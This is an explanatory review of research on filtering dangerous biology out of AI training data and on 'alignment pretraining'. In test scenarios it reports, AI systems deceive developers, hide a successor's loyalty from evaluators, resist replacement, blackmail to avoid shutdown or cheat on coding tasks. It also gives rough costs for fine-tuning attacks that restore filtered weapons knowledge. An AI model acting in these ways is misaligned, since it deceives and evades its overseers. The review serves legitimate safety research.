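In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep 6.9-billion-parameter models from learning the biology behind biological threats. The team came from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The questions are not dangerous in themselves, so the team could be fairly open about its data, as EleutherAI explains in the accompanying blog post, also called *Deep Ignorance*.

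The filter has two steps. First, a language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and a program searched more than 400 million training documents for those terms. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then read each flagged document and estimated how likely it was to contain the unwanted knowledge. A page about washing salad might mention two terms on the list and still pass, because the classifier uses context. Searching for words takes little computation, and the classifier read only about one document in twelve, so its work took an estimated 0.83 percent of the computation used to train a model.

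The team trained an unfiltered model and two filtered ones on 550 billion tokens each.

| Model | Pretraining documents removed | Midtraining documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | None |
| Weak filter | 8.42% (keyword list alone) | 4.96% (keyword list, then classifier) |
| Strong filter | 8.42% (keyword list alone) | 9.36% (keyword list alone) |

The strong filter is therefore just the keyword list. In midtraining, the classifier let through 47 percent of the documents the list had flagged, so the list alone probably removes a lot of ordinary science. Even so, neither filter noticeably lowered scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. On the strictest version of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

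They suggest that filtering works better for biology than it had for toxicity because a precise fact appears in relatively few documents, while a model can pick up abusive or compliant habits from many parts of the web. They also attacked the models published by Maini and colleagues and found that filtering harmful text had not consistently made those models more resistant to fine-tuning.

### Why a multiple-choice test can overstate knowledge

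Random guessing scores 25 percent on WMDP-Bio. But the correct option is often the longest one, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. A model can learn habits like this from other tests and use them without knowing any biology. The team trained its models only until the unfiltered one reached 50 percent on WMDP-Bio, just 4 points above the longest-answer rule. A score of 50 percent is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the subject, and a filtered model that scored 40 percent might know none of it.

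The team made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they hid the options so the model couldn't compare them with one another. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, corrected for length, and took the most probable answer as its choice. Filtering beat the best post-training safeguards on the second version but did worse than them on the first.

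Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested its own filter with questions from the wider WMDP test. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a group often abbreviated to CBRN. They report a 33 percent reduction in accuracy relative to guessing. The score itself fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, or by about three questions in every hundred. The larger figure comes from counting only the part of each score that exceeds the 25 percent a guesser would get:

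(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering removed about a third of the above-chance score. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be as small as 25 percent or as large as 41 percent if both were off by the full margin in opposite directions. The unfiltered model answered about one question in three correctly, so there was little knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose, but they left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

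Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier on documents that language models had written as examples of harmful and harmless text. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both harmful documents missed and harmless ones wrongly flagged. Running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. When they added Sonnet as a second step, the filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the weapons questions rather than lowering it. They suspect that the artificial test documents differed too much from real web pages. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether a filter works.

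Other companies say they filter too, but they publish little about it. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the documentation for an open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and copyright. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned such filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

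### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or drop a long article as a whole, even if only two of its sentences are about the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as their proxy and tried to produce models that know little about it but are still competent in biology.

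Suppose an article about a flood contains the sentence "The crew rescued forty people and treated two for hypothermia", and a classifier marks the last four words as medical. Loss masking keeps those words in the model's input, but training doesn't adjust its parameters to predict them. They still provide context for the rest of the article, so the model may learn something from them indirectly. Removal replaces each marked token with a placeholder, which leaves the model less to learn from, but some sentences no longer make sense.

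Rathi and Radford found medical tokens using an existing tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. To catch whole phrases, they also labelled neighbouring tokens with weaker activations. Labelling a full corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters.

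In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced knowledge of medicine as much as document filtering did, with less damage to knowledge of biology. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model did. It would need about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the model filtered by token removal, and about 1/30 of that used to train the model filtered by document.

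Prediction improves slowly as computation grows, so a 7,000-fold setback in computation doesn't mean that the model knows 7,000 times less. Counted in doublings of computation, token removal set the model back by about 13 and document filtering by about 5. Other tests also showed a large effect. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. On common health questions, another language model judged answers from the token-filtered models to be correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

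Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model without medical knowledge can still learn to refuse medical questions. They fine-tuned the models to decline health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused held-out health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

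This differs from the toxicity results, in which models trained on less abuse were worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can learn to refuse medical questions by separating unfamiliar words from familiar ones. This method doesn't work for toxic remarks, which consist mostly of words that the model has seen in other contexts. The filtered models were poor at telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease, so a developer would find it hard to teach such a model to answer questions on one and refuse the other.

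Token filtering also depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this lowers performance on everything else. Rathi and Radford found that larger models trained on text filtered this heavily recovered much of their general ability but remained weak in medicine.

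### How much retraining brings the knowledge back?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on the text that the developer left out. A safeguard should therefore be judged by its tamper resistance, which is how much further training it withstands before it fails. The usual post-training safeguards often fail after several hundred training steps or fewer.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the 24,453 documents they had used to build the keyword list, going through the collection twice for a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the filtered biology knowledge either. The same articles quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which trains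 a model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations.

Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of the tokens used to train the models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such attack takes close to 10 hours on a single high-end processor and that reversing the filter costs less than $100.

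O'Brien and colleagues agree that the need for computation would not stop an attacker, but they think the need for data might. Experts spent over $200,000 to produce the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover only a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Someone who wanted to teach a model truly dangerous material would have to find or write it and know enough to judge whether it was correct. This argument is reasonable when the knowledge is scarce or scattered, but nobody has measured how much such a dataset would cost or how well it would work.

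The argument for filtering largely fails for biological models. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from words. Scientists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. Two well-known open-weight biological models were trained without some viral data for safety reasons. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open's excluded a large set of viral proteins. But public databases contain most of these sequences, so others could train the models on them.

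Maiwald and colleagues tested such exclusions by training ESM-2-type models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting viral sequences but about as good on other proteins. The gap on viral sequences grew with model size. The team also compared predicted mutation effects with laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation between the two rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest model without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the increase was almost the same in both cases.

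The effect of filtering varied widely among viral families. Retroviruses alone accounted for about 78 percent of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences. They were also the only family for which the team could be confident that filtering had worsened predictions of mutation effects. Filtering can only remove ability that a model would otherwise have had, and the unfiltered models did best on retroviruses. A developer who reports one average for "viruses" could therefore mislead readers about the protection against any particular one.

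Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, full recovery took 12 to 20 processor-hours and cost $47 to $79. By a rough estimate, this is less than half a percent of the computation used to train it. Even without viral data, fine-tuning on laboratory results for other proteins closed 63 percent of the original gap in predicting viral mutation effects. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still predicted these effects better, so the filter retained some effect.

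Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. One of their results supports controls on data. When they removed only some viral families, the models' performance fell mostly on those families, because the models learned little about them from related viruses. Restricting some sequences could therefore matter even if most viral data stayed public.

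Researchers disagree on whether larger models are easier or harder to retrain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues, who studied proteins, found that they needed more. Rathi and Radford also gave larger models more text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Both found that, before any retraining, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was wider at larger sizes. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences they found between sizes.

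### Making the missing knowledge harder to learn

If a model can learn the missing material so easily, a developer might try to do more than leave the text out. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the documents on the unwanted subject in two versions. One contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text radically and kept returning to school-level cell biology. They added this material in midtraining, hoping that an attacker would have to correct false information as well as supply what was missing.

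The team found no convincing improvement over filtering alone when they also trained the models on false biology documents, although the models seemed to relearn the subject slightly more slowly under attack. The false documents often raised scores on the biology test. The team suspects that the documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to exploit shortcuts in the questions. They also wrote each document separately, so the errors probably didn't form a coherent false picture that a model could learn.

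Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a method that uses the removed text as a negative example. They first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the tokens. They then trained on the rest as usual, but after every 50 steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

θ ← θ − η∇L(remaining text)

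θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the prediction error, η for the size of an ordinary step and c for the strength of the suppression. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting it improves prediction and adding it makes prediction worse. For the medical steps, Glarou and Jaggi used the most clearly medical documents, which account for 5 percent of the original tokens.

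They then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could before any fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
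| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, suppression meant that an attacker needed 20 times as much fine-tuning, and this advantage grew with each increase in size. General performance changed little, although the models got worse at biology questions. The amount of fine-tuning is still tiny in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 1.6 million words, or some 300 research papers. At the processor speed Maiwald and colleagues assume, the attack would take under a minute. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this limit. They also trained only one model per condition.

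Filtering alone failed after 0.1 million tokens here, while *Deep Ignorance* reports resistance to 305 million. The two teams used different tests, since Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted medical papers and *Deep Ignorance* measured how well they answered questions. A model can probably get better at predicting papers just by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but it has to learn facts to answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi's results partly fit this explanation. They continued the attack on their two largest models well after prediction of the papers had recovered, and the models with suppression still did worse on medical questions than those with document filtering alone. A claim about tamper resistance therefore means little unless it specifies the test used to judge when a safeguard has failed.

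### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but the model can still use information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues showed this by asking models 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers, with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. With the summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well.

Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking complements filtering because it interferes with a model's use of text on the subject, while filtering holds up better under fine-tuning. Combining them also improved resistance to prompts that contain many worked examples. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied text on the subject in the prompt.

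This weakness can be useful to a company that runs the model on its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive research only when it is working for a trusted user, such as a vetted laboratory. This would work only if the company also kept untrusted users from supplying the material themselves.

### Does filtering still matter for the most capable models?

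All of these experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and most tested whether the model could predict text or answer single questions. Leading models are far larger, and they can search the web and work on a problem for hours. Researchers disagree about whether filtering would still provide much protection in such models.

One objection to filtering is that a model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add little. This reply is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, where a capable model could also explain the papers it finds, combine them and help when something goes wrong.

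A model may also work out the missing facts. In the invented medical world described in the section on toxic text, small models inferred removed statements from related ones. The protein models, by contrast, learned little about a missing viral family from other families. Neither result shows what a much more capable model could infer. Rathi and Radford think filtering might become less useful again once models are large enough, because they could learn from the few dangerous passages that every filter misses. They would still filter, because a model that doesn't know an answer has to reason its way to it in writing, which gives a monitoring system more to detect. This helps only when the developer runs the model and can watch its reasoning.

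A broader filter would make inference harder. But removing most of virology and chemistry would also produce a worse assistant for doctors and researchers.

Anthropic has become more reserved about filtering since its 2025 experiment. Its later post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument". The company's main objection is that filtering produces a single model with fixed abilities. If a developer wanted to offer advanced virology to vetted laboratories but not to everyone else, it would have to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the largest sizes.

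GRAM, a method that researchers at AE Studio developed with Anthropic, is an alternative to filtering. It adds a separate group of artificial neurons to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, updates only the virology group and leaves the rest of the network fixed. The developer can later delete that group or keep it, so with four subjects, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering and was similarly resistant to fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and says it may never use GRAM in its products.

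Rathi and Radford propose a cheaper way to produce public and restricted versions of a model. The developer could release the filtered model publicly and continue training a copy on the withheld text for approved users. They expect this extra training to be fairly efficient for a developer but still expensive for an attacker.

Cybersecurity is a harder case than virology because finding or exploiting a flaw in a program mostly takes the ability to read code and understand how it can fail, which a programmer also needs to fix the flaw. A developer can delete articles about attacks, but deleting that ability would ruin a coding assistant. In the GRAM experiments, which covered cybersecurity and three other subjects, deleting the group of neurons for cybersecurity made the model worse at predicting text about it. But the team didn't test whether the model could still find or exploit flaws. Anthropic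 acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with ordinary knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

Much of the dispute over filtering depends on who controls the finished model. A company that serves a model from its own computers can screen prompts and answers, suspend users and update its safeguards after an attack. Filtering only adds another layer of protection to these, so the company may reasonably decide that the loss to science is too great to justify it. The developer of an open-weight model has no such controls after release, so the knowledge in the parameters matters much more.

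The researchers who found the best results don't consider filtering sufficient. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and he expects aggressive filtering to fail as models improve. He wants developers to invest in safeguards that would also stop a model from learning or reasoning about the subject later. In another post, he finds it hard to reconcile his team's results and Anthropic's with negative ones from OpenAI. A published comparison of filtered and unfiltered models much larger than 1 billion parameters would do more to settle the question than further tests at that size.

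### The same filter in a censor's hands

The same methods could filter out topics other than weapons. A government could list terms about a massacre, a banned religion or an opposition party and require developers to remove every document that contains two of them. Filtering might suit a censor better than refusals, because a user who is refused at least learns that there is something to ask about. A model that has never read about an event would give a vague or wrong answer, and the user might not notice. More precise token filters and classifiers that need less compute would also make such censorship more accurate and easier to carry out.

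One worry about censors using filtering is that a gap in a model's knowledge is harder to notice than a refusal. This worry remains even though censors don't need this research to suppress topics. They can already order companies to block topics or train models to avoid them, and word lists are decades old.

Filtering may work less well for censorship than for keeping weapons knowledge out of a model, because it lasts only where the missing text is hard to get. Retraining a model on weapons-related material requires documents that few people have and few can judge. News reports and histories of a suppressed event are usually available somewhere, so someone with an open-weight model could add them with a short fine-tuning run or paste an article into the prompt. The ease of restoring missing text worries safety researchers, but it also protects against censorship. It does less for people who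 can use only a hosted chatbot and have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Those people need to know what a developer has removed. The developer of a weapons filter can't publish the deleted documents, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs as a precaution, although they released their code and models. But a developer can publish the definition of each excluded subject, the share of documents removed and the rate of mistaken removals. It can also let outside researchers compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one on history, politics and religion. A filter that covers only weapons shouldn't change those results, so a large gap would be evidence that the developer had removed something else.

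## Does training text about AI change how a model behaves?

Training text about AI might affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows, because the finished model is itself an AI system and its developer tells it so. The web contains decades of fiction about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off, as well as technical essays on why future systems might do the same. A model could learn from this text that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same when its prompt identifies it as an AI system.

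This idea is called self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout (2025), argued that a powerful model trained to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies at a small scale, and then try them at a large company. Turner also told the news site Transformer that the idea was "pretty hypothetical" (*Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*).

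The proposed mechanism starts from the fact that a speaker's next words are easier to predict if you know what kind of person is speaking. Minder and colleagues use the word "persona" for the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, and post-training builds the assistant out of parts of them. The words "You are an AI assistant" then lead the model to draw on whatever its training text associates with AI assistants. Suppose an operator tells the model that a newer version will replace it tomorrow. If most AI characters in its training text resist replacement, resistance is a likely continuation, even though nobody gave the model a goal of survival.

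### Four models with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the first controlled test of whether training text about AI changes how a model behaves in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, and all four received the same post-training.

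The team trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed every document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional AI such as HAL 9000 or a technical term such as "large language model". They also removed documents that contained both a word like "robot" and a negative word like "kills". The filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and the team repeated other documents to replace it. The filter was deliberately broad, so it also removed neutral material, such as a news report on a public meeting about military uses of AI.

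The third and fourth models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the total. In the third model's documents, an AI faces a choice and does something misaligned, such as deceiving its developers. In the fourth model's, it faces the same kind of choice and does the right thing.

To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned action usually brings something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or protection from shutdown.

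Language models wrote the synthetic documents from the same questions. For each of the 2,671 questions based on blog posts, essays and podcasts, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses the aligned action, and about as many in which it chooses the misaligned one. The documents were news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories, and they explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The models wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook.

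The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, averaged over several wordings and both orders of the options. The figures after post-training come from tests using the prompt "You are an AI assistant."

| Text about AI | Base model, questions with documents | Base model, questions without | After post-training, questions with documents | After post-training, questions without |
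|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions. The evidence that misaligned-AI documents do harm is much weaker. The base models trained on ordinary text and on misaligned-AI documents both scored close to the 50 percent expected from random choice, so they hardly preferred either option. The misaligned-AI documents raised the rate by 6 points on the questions they were based on and did not raise it on the others.

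Filtering lowered the rate, but it removed neutral and technical writing about AI along with the frightening stories, so the stories may not have caused the higher rate. Filtering also made little further difference once the aligned documents were present. A base model with both had a rate of 4 percent, and after post-training, models with the aligned documents had rates of 11 percent with filtering and 12 percent without. A developer who wants this effect can therefore add aligned documents without filtering the web text.

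### After post-training

Post-training lowered the ordinary model's rate by only 4 points, and the rate of the model trained on aligned-AI documents rose slightly, from 9 to 12 percent. Tice and colleagues attribute that rise to a mismatch in the data. The safety examples in post-training, from the public Olmo 3 data, were mostly about users asking for dangerous or toxic material, while the aligned-AI documents were about risks such as deception and power-seeking. The same mismatch may explain why the ordinary model improved so little. Telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered the rates to 34 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for the other.

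The model trained with misaligned-AI documents had the highest rate before post-training but ended at 27 percent, below both the ordinary and the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has seen a lot of it early on, as Li, Chen and colleagues found when they added 4chan posts to pretraining. But the rate had already fallen substantially before post-training, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misaligned-AI documents had not changed.

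The timing of the documents also mattered. The base model chose the misaligned action 67 percent of the time when the team added misaligned-AI documents only in midtraining, and 74 percent when they added them in a short stage after midtraining. Both rates are well above chance and are the study's best evidence that text about badly behaved AI can make a model choose badly. After post-training, both models still chose the misaligned action about 47 percent of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. Early exposure therefore seemed to help and late exposure to harm, but the team trained each model only once, and the earlier findings on random seeds are a reason not to rely much on this contrast.

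### Adding the documents late

Aligned-AI documents also worked when they came late.

| When the aligned-AI documents were added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9% | 12% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 20% |
| Short stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 14% |

A tenth or less of the text therefore gave most of the benefit. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation. One likely reason is that the most recent training text strongly influences a model. Another is that a modest number of documents may be enough, since the rates during midtraining settled early. Adding the documents late lets a developer revise them and try again on an existing base model. At this size, a full training run costs about $35,000, while generating a billion tokens of synthetic documents cost about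 $500.

Minder and colleagues got a different result with the first-person reflections introduced in the section on toxic text. Only reflections added from the start improved choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, and only those changed which values the model put first. Models trained with them from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, whereas all the others favoured learning and creativity. The amount of text can't explain the difference, because the midtraining version used the same reflections.

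The two studies may be compatible, because Tice and colleagues' documents describe situations very close to the test questions, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were unlike anything in the reflections. Text added late in training may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations, but applying a value in new ones may require earlier and more varied exposure. Nobody has tested this directly.

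The average score on seven ordinary capability tests also fell, from 49 percent without the documents to 45 percent when they were present throughout training and 47 percent when they came late. When they were present throughout, the largest drops were 11 points each, on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning. Each condition was run only once, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance.

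### How much the questions can prove

The experiment's main weakness is that the team wrote the documents from the test questions. A model trained on thousands of stories in which an AI declines to sabotage its successor has practically been given the answer. The textbook questions are a partial check, but the same language model wrote them, in the same format and on many of the same themes.

Other documents about good AI did much worse than the documents based on the questions. Tice and colleagues tried classic fiction with AI characters added, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion, and stories about a virtuous character with a made-up name. The team points out that much of a story's text is plot and scenery, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not be able to apply a story's lesson in a very different setting. Still, nearly a billion tokens of admirable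 AI characters should have helped more if a model simply absorbed the general reputation of AI from its training text.

Well-trained models also do well on this test without added documents about aligned AI. Given the same prompt, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, two models of similar size, chose the misaligned action 13 and 14 percent of the time, almost as rarely as the post-trained model that had been trained on those documents. The comparison is loose because the Olmo models had different pretraining and more extensive post-training. Still, it suggests that the experiment's baseline model was weak, and that a developer with better training methods would gain less from adding such documents.

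The effect persisted after the team fine-tuned the models on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code. But when they fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four models developed emergent misalignment, and the aligned-AI documents did not consistently prevent it.

Two-option questions also measure what a model picks from a list, which may differ from what it does over a long task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this with three versions of a larger model, similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned-AI documents, another on 230,000 of the misaligned-AI documents, and the third on neither. All three then had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics,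 code and reasoning, without safety training that could have hidden the effect.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. This pattern disappeared in more realistic tests. The chat tests included real ChatGPT conversations likely to elicit deception and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid replacement. In these tests, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as those trained on neither, and on most tests the kind of document made little difference. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

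OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make AI misbehaviour a more prominent concept in the model, so it learns good behaviour faster during reinforcement learning. This mechanism differs from imitation, and it might also explain why Tice and colleagues' model with early misaligned-AI documents improved so much. However, the team used only this one set of documents and mixed in no ordinary text. They also warn that such documents could teach a model to recognise safety tests, which would raise its scores without making it safer.

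### The same method with concern for animals

Most post-training already teaches honesty and obedience, which makes it hard to isolate what documents about AI contribute. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tests whether documents can instil a value, and it uses concern for animals partly because post-training rarely covers it.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 2,500 synthetic documents, mostly in the style of institutional reports. The documents present animal welfare as something competent institutions take into account, without ever telling the reader to care about animals. They also claim that concern for other species arises by itself in AI assistants given the usual training in helpfulness and honesty. The template for the documents attributes this claim to recent research at Berkeley. Brazilek and Tidmarsh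 found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective, but a developer who uses them may also be teaching the model false claims about research.

A second copy of the model trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The test, called ANIMA, has 26 open-ended questions on subjects such as farming and city planning. Another language model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considers the animals' interests and proposes practical ways to reduce harm. The model trained on documents scored 77 percent, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40 percent. However, the documents contained about 27 times as many training tokens, so the result is weak evidence about which format is better.

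Ordinary fine-tuning then removed the advantage.

| Ordinary fine-tuning examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The last gap is too small to be statistically significant. It closed partly because the second model improved, which is odd given that the training had nothing to do with animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the two sets of questions and answers differed in structure.

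Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that this conflicts with *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice and colleagues, in which the effects survived much more post-training. They suggest this is because they started from a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues added documents to base models. But in a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh did start from a base model, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion score. The amount of added data seems at least as likely an explanation, because even the smallest amount in *Alignment Pretraining* was about 100 times larger.

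The base-model experiment also gives some support to the persona account. One set of documents said that AI assistants care about animals, and another praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. The first set made the model noticeably more compassionate, as one would expect if the model applies what it learned about AI assistants to itself.

Models trained on these documents also showed more compassion towards people, a subject the documents never mentioned, than models trained on documents about urban density. This difference persisted after fine-tuning. Scores for power-seeking, acceptance of correction and resistance to jailbreaks did not change significantly. These results come from many comparisons on one small model, scored by an automatic grader that nobody has checked against human experts.

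### When later examples conflict with the documents

Some examples in real post-training data will mistakenly reward behaviour the developer doesn't want. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such examples in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of midtraining documents describes clerks who follow a Charter, which gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work. Another describes clerks who always hire the cheapest crew.

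After midtraining the largest model on 190 million tokens, the team fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter and the price pointed to the same crew. The model could learn from these examples how to do the job, but not which motive to follow. The team then tested it on assignments where the two conflicted. The model followed the Charter 90 percent of the time when it had been midtrained on the Charter documents, and hired the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time after midtraining on the other set. The fine-tuning examples were identical in both cases, so the documents determined how the model interpreted them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had reported the same kind of effect in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using documents about a developer's written rules for its model.

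But the effect was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter choices fell from 90 to 13 percent in the first model, and choices of the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 percent in the second. Smaller models and models with different amounts of midtraining were also sensitive to such changes.

The documents also did little to fill gaps in the examples. In another test, the fine-tuning data demonstrated only five of the Charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never seen the Charter documents. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gains shrank when the team replaced worked examples of those two clauses in the midtraining documents with general descriptions. This limitation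 is serious because developers want such documents mainly for situations they can't demonstrate in advance.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect as well. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the Charter documents raised Charter choices by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, its reasoning often mentioned the Charter, sometimes word for word, but the model still hired the cheapest crew.

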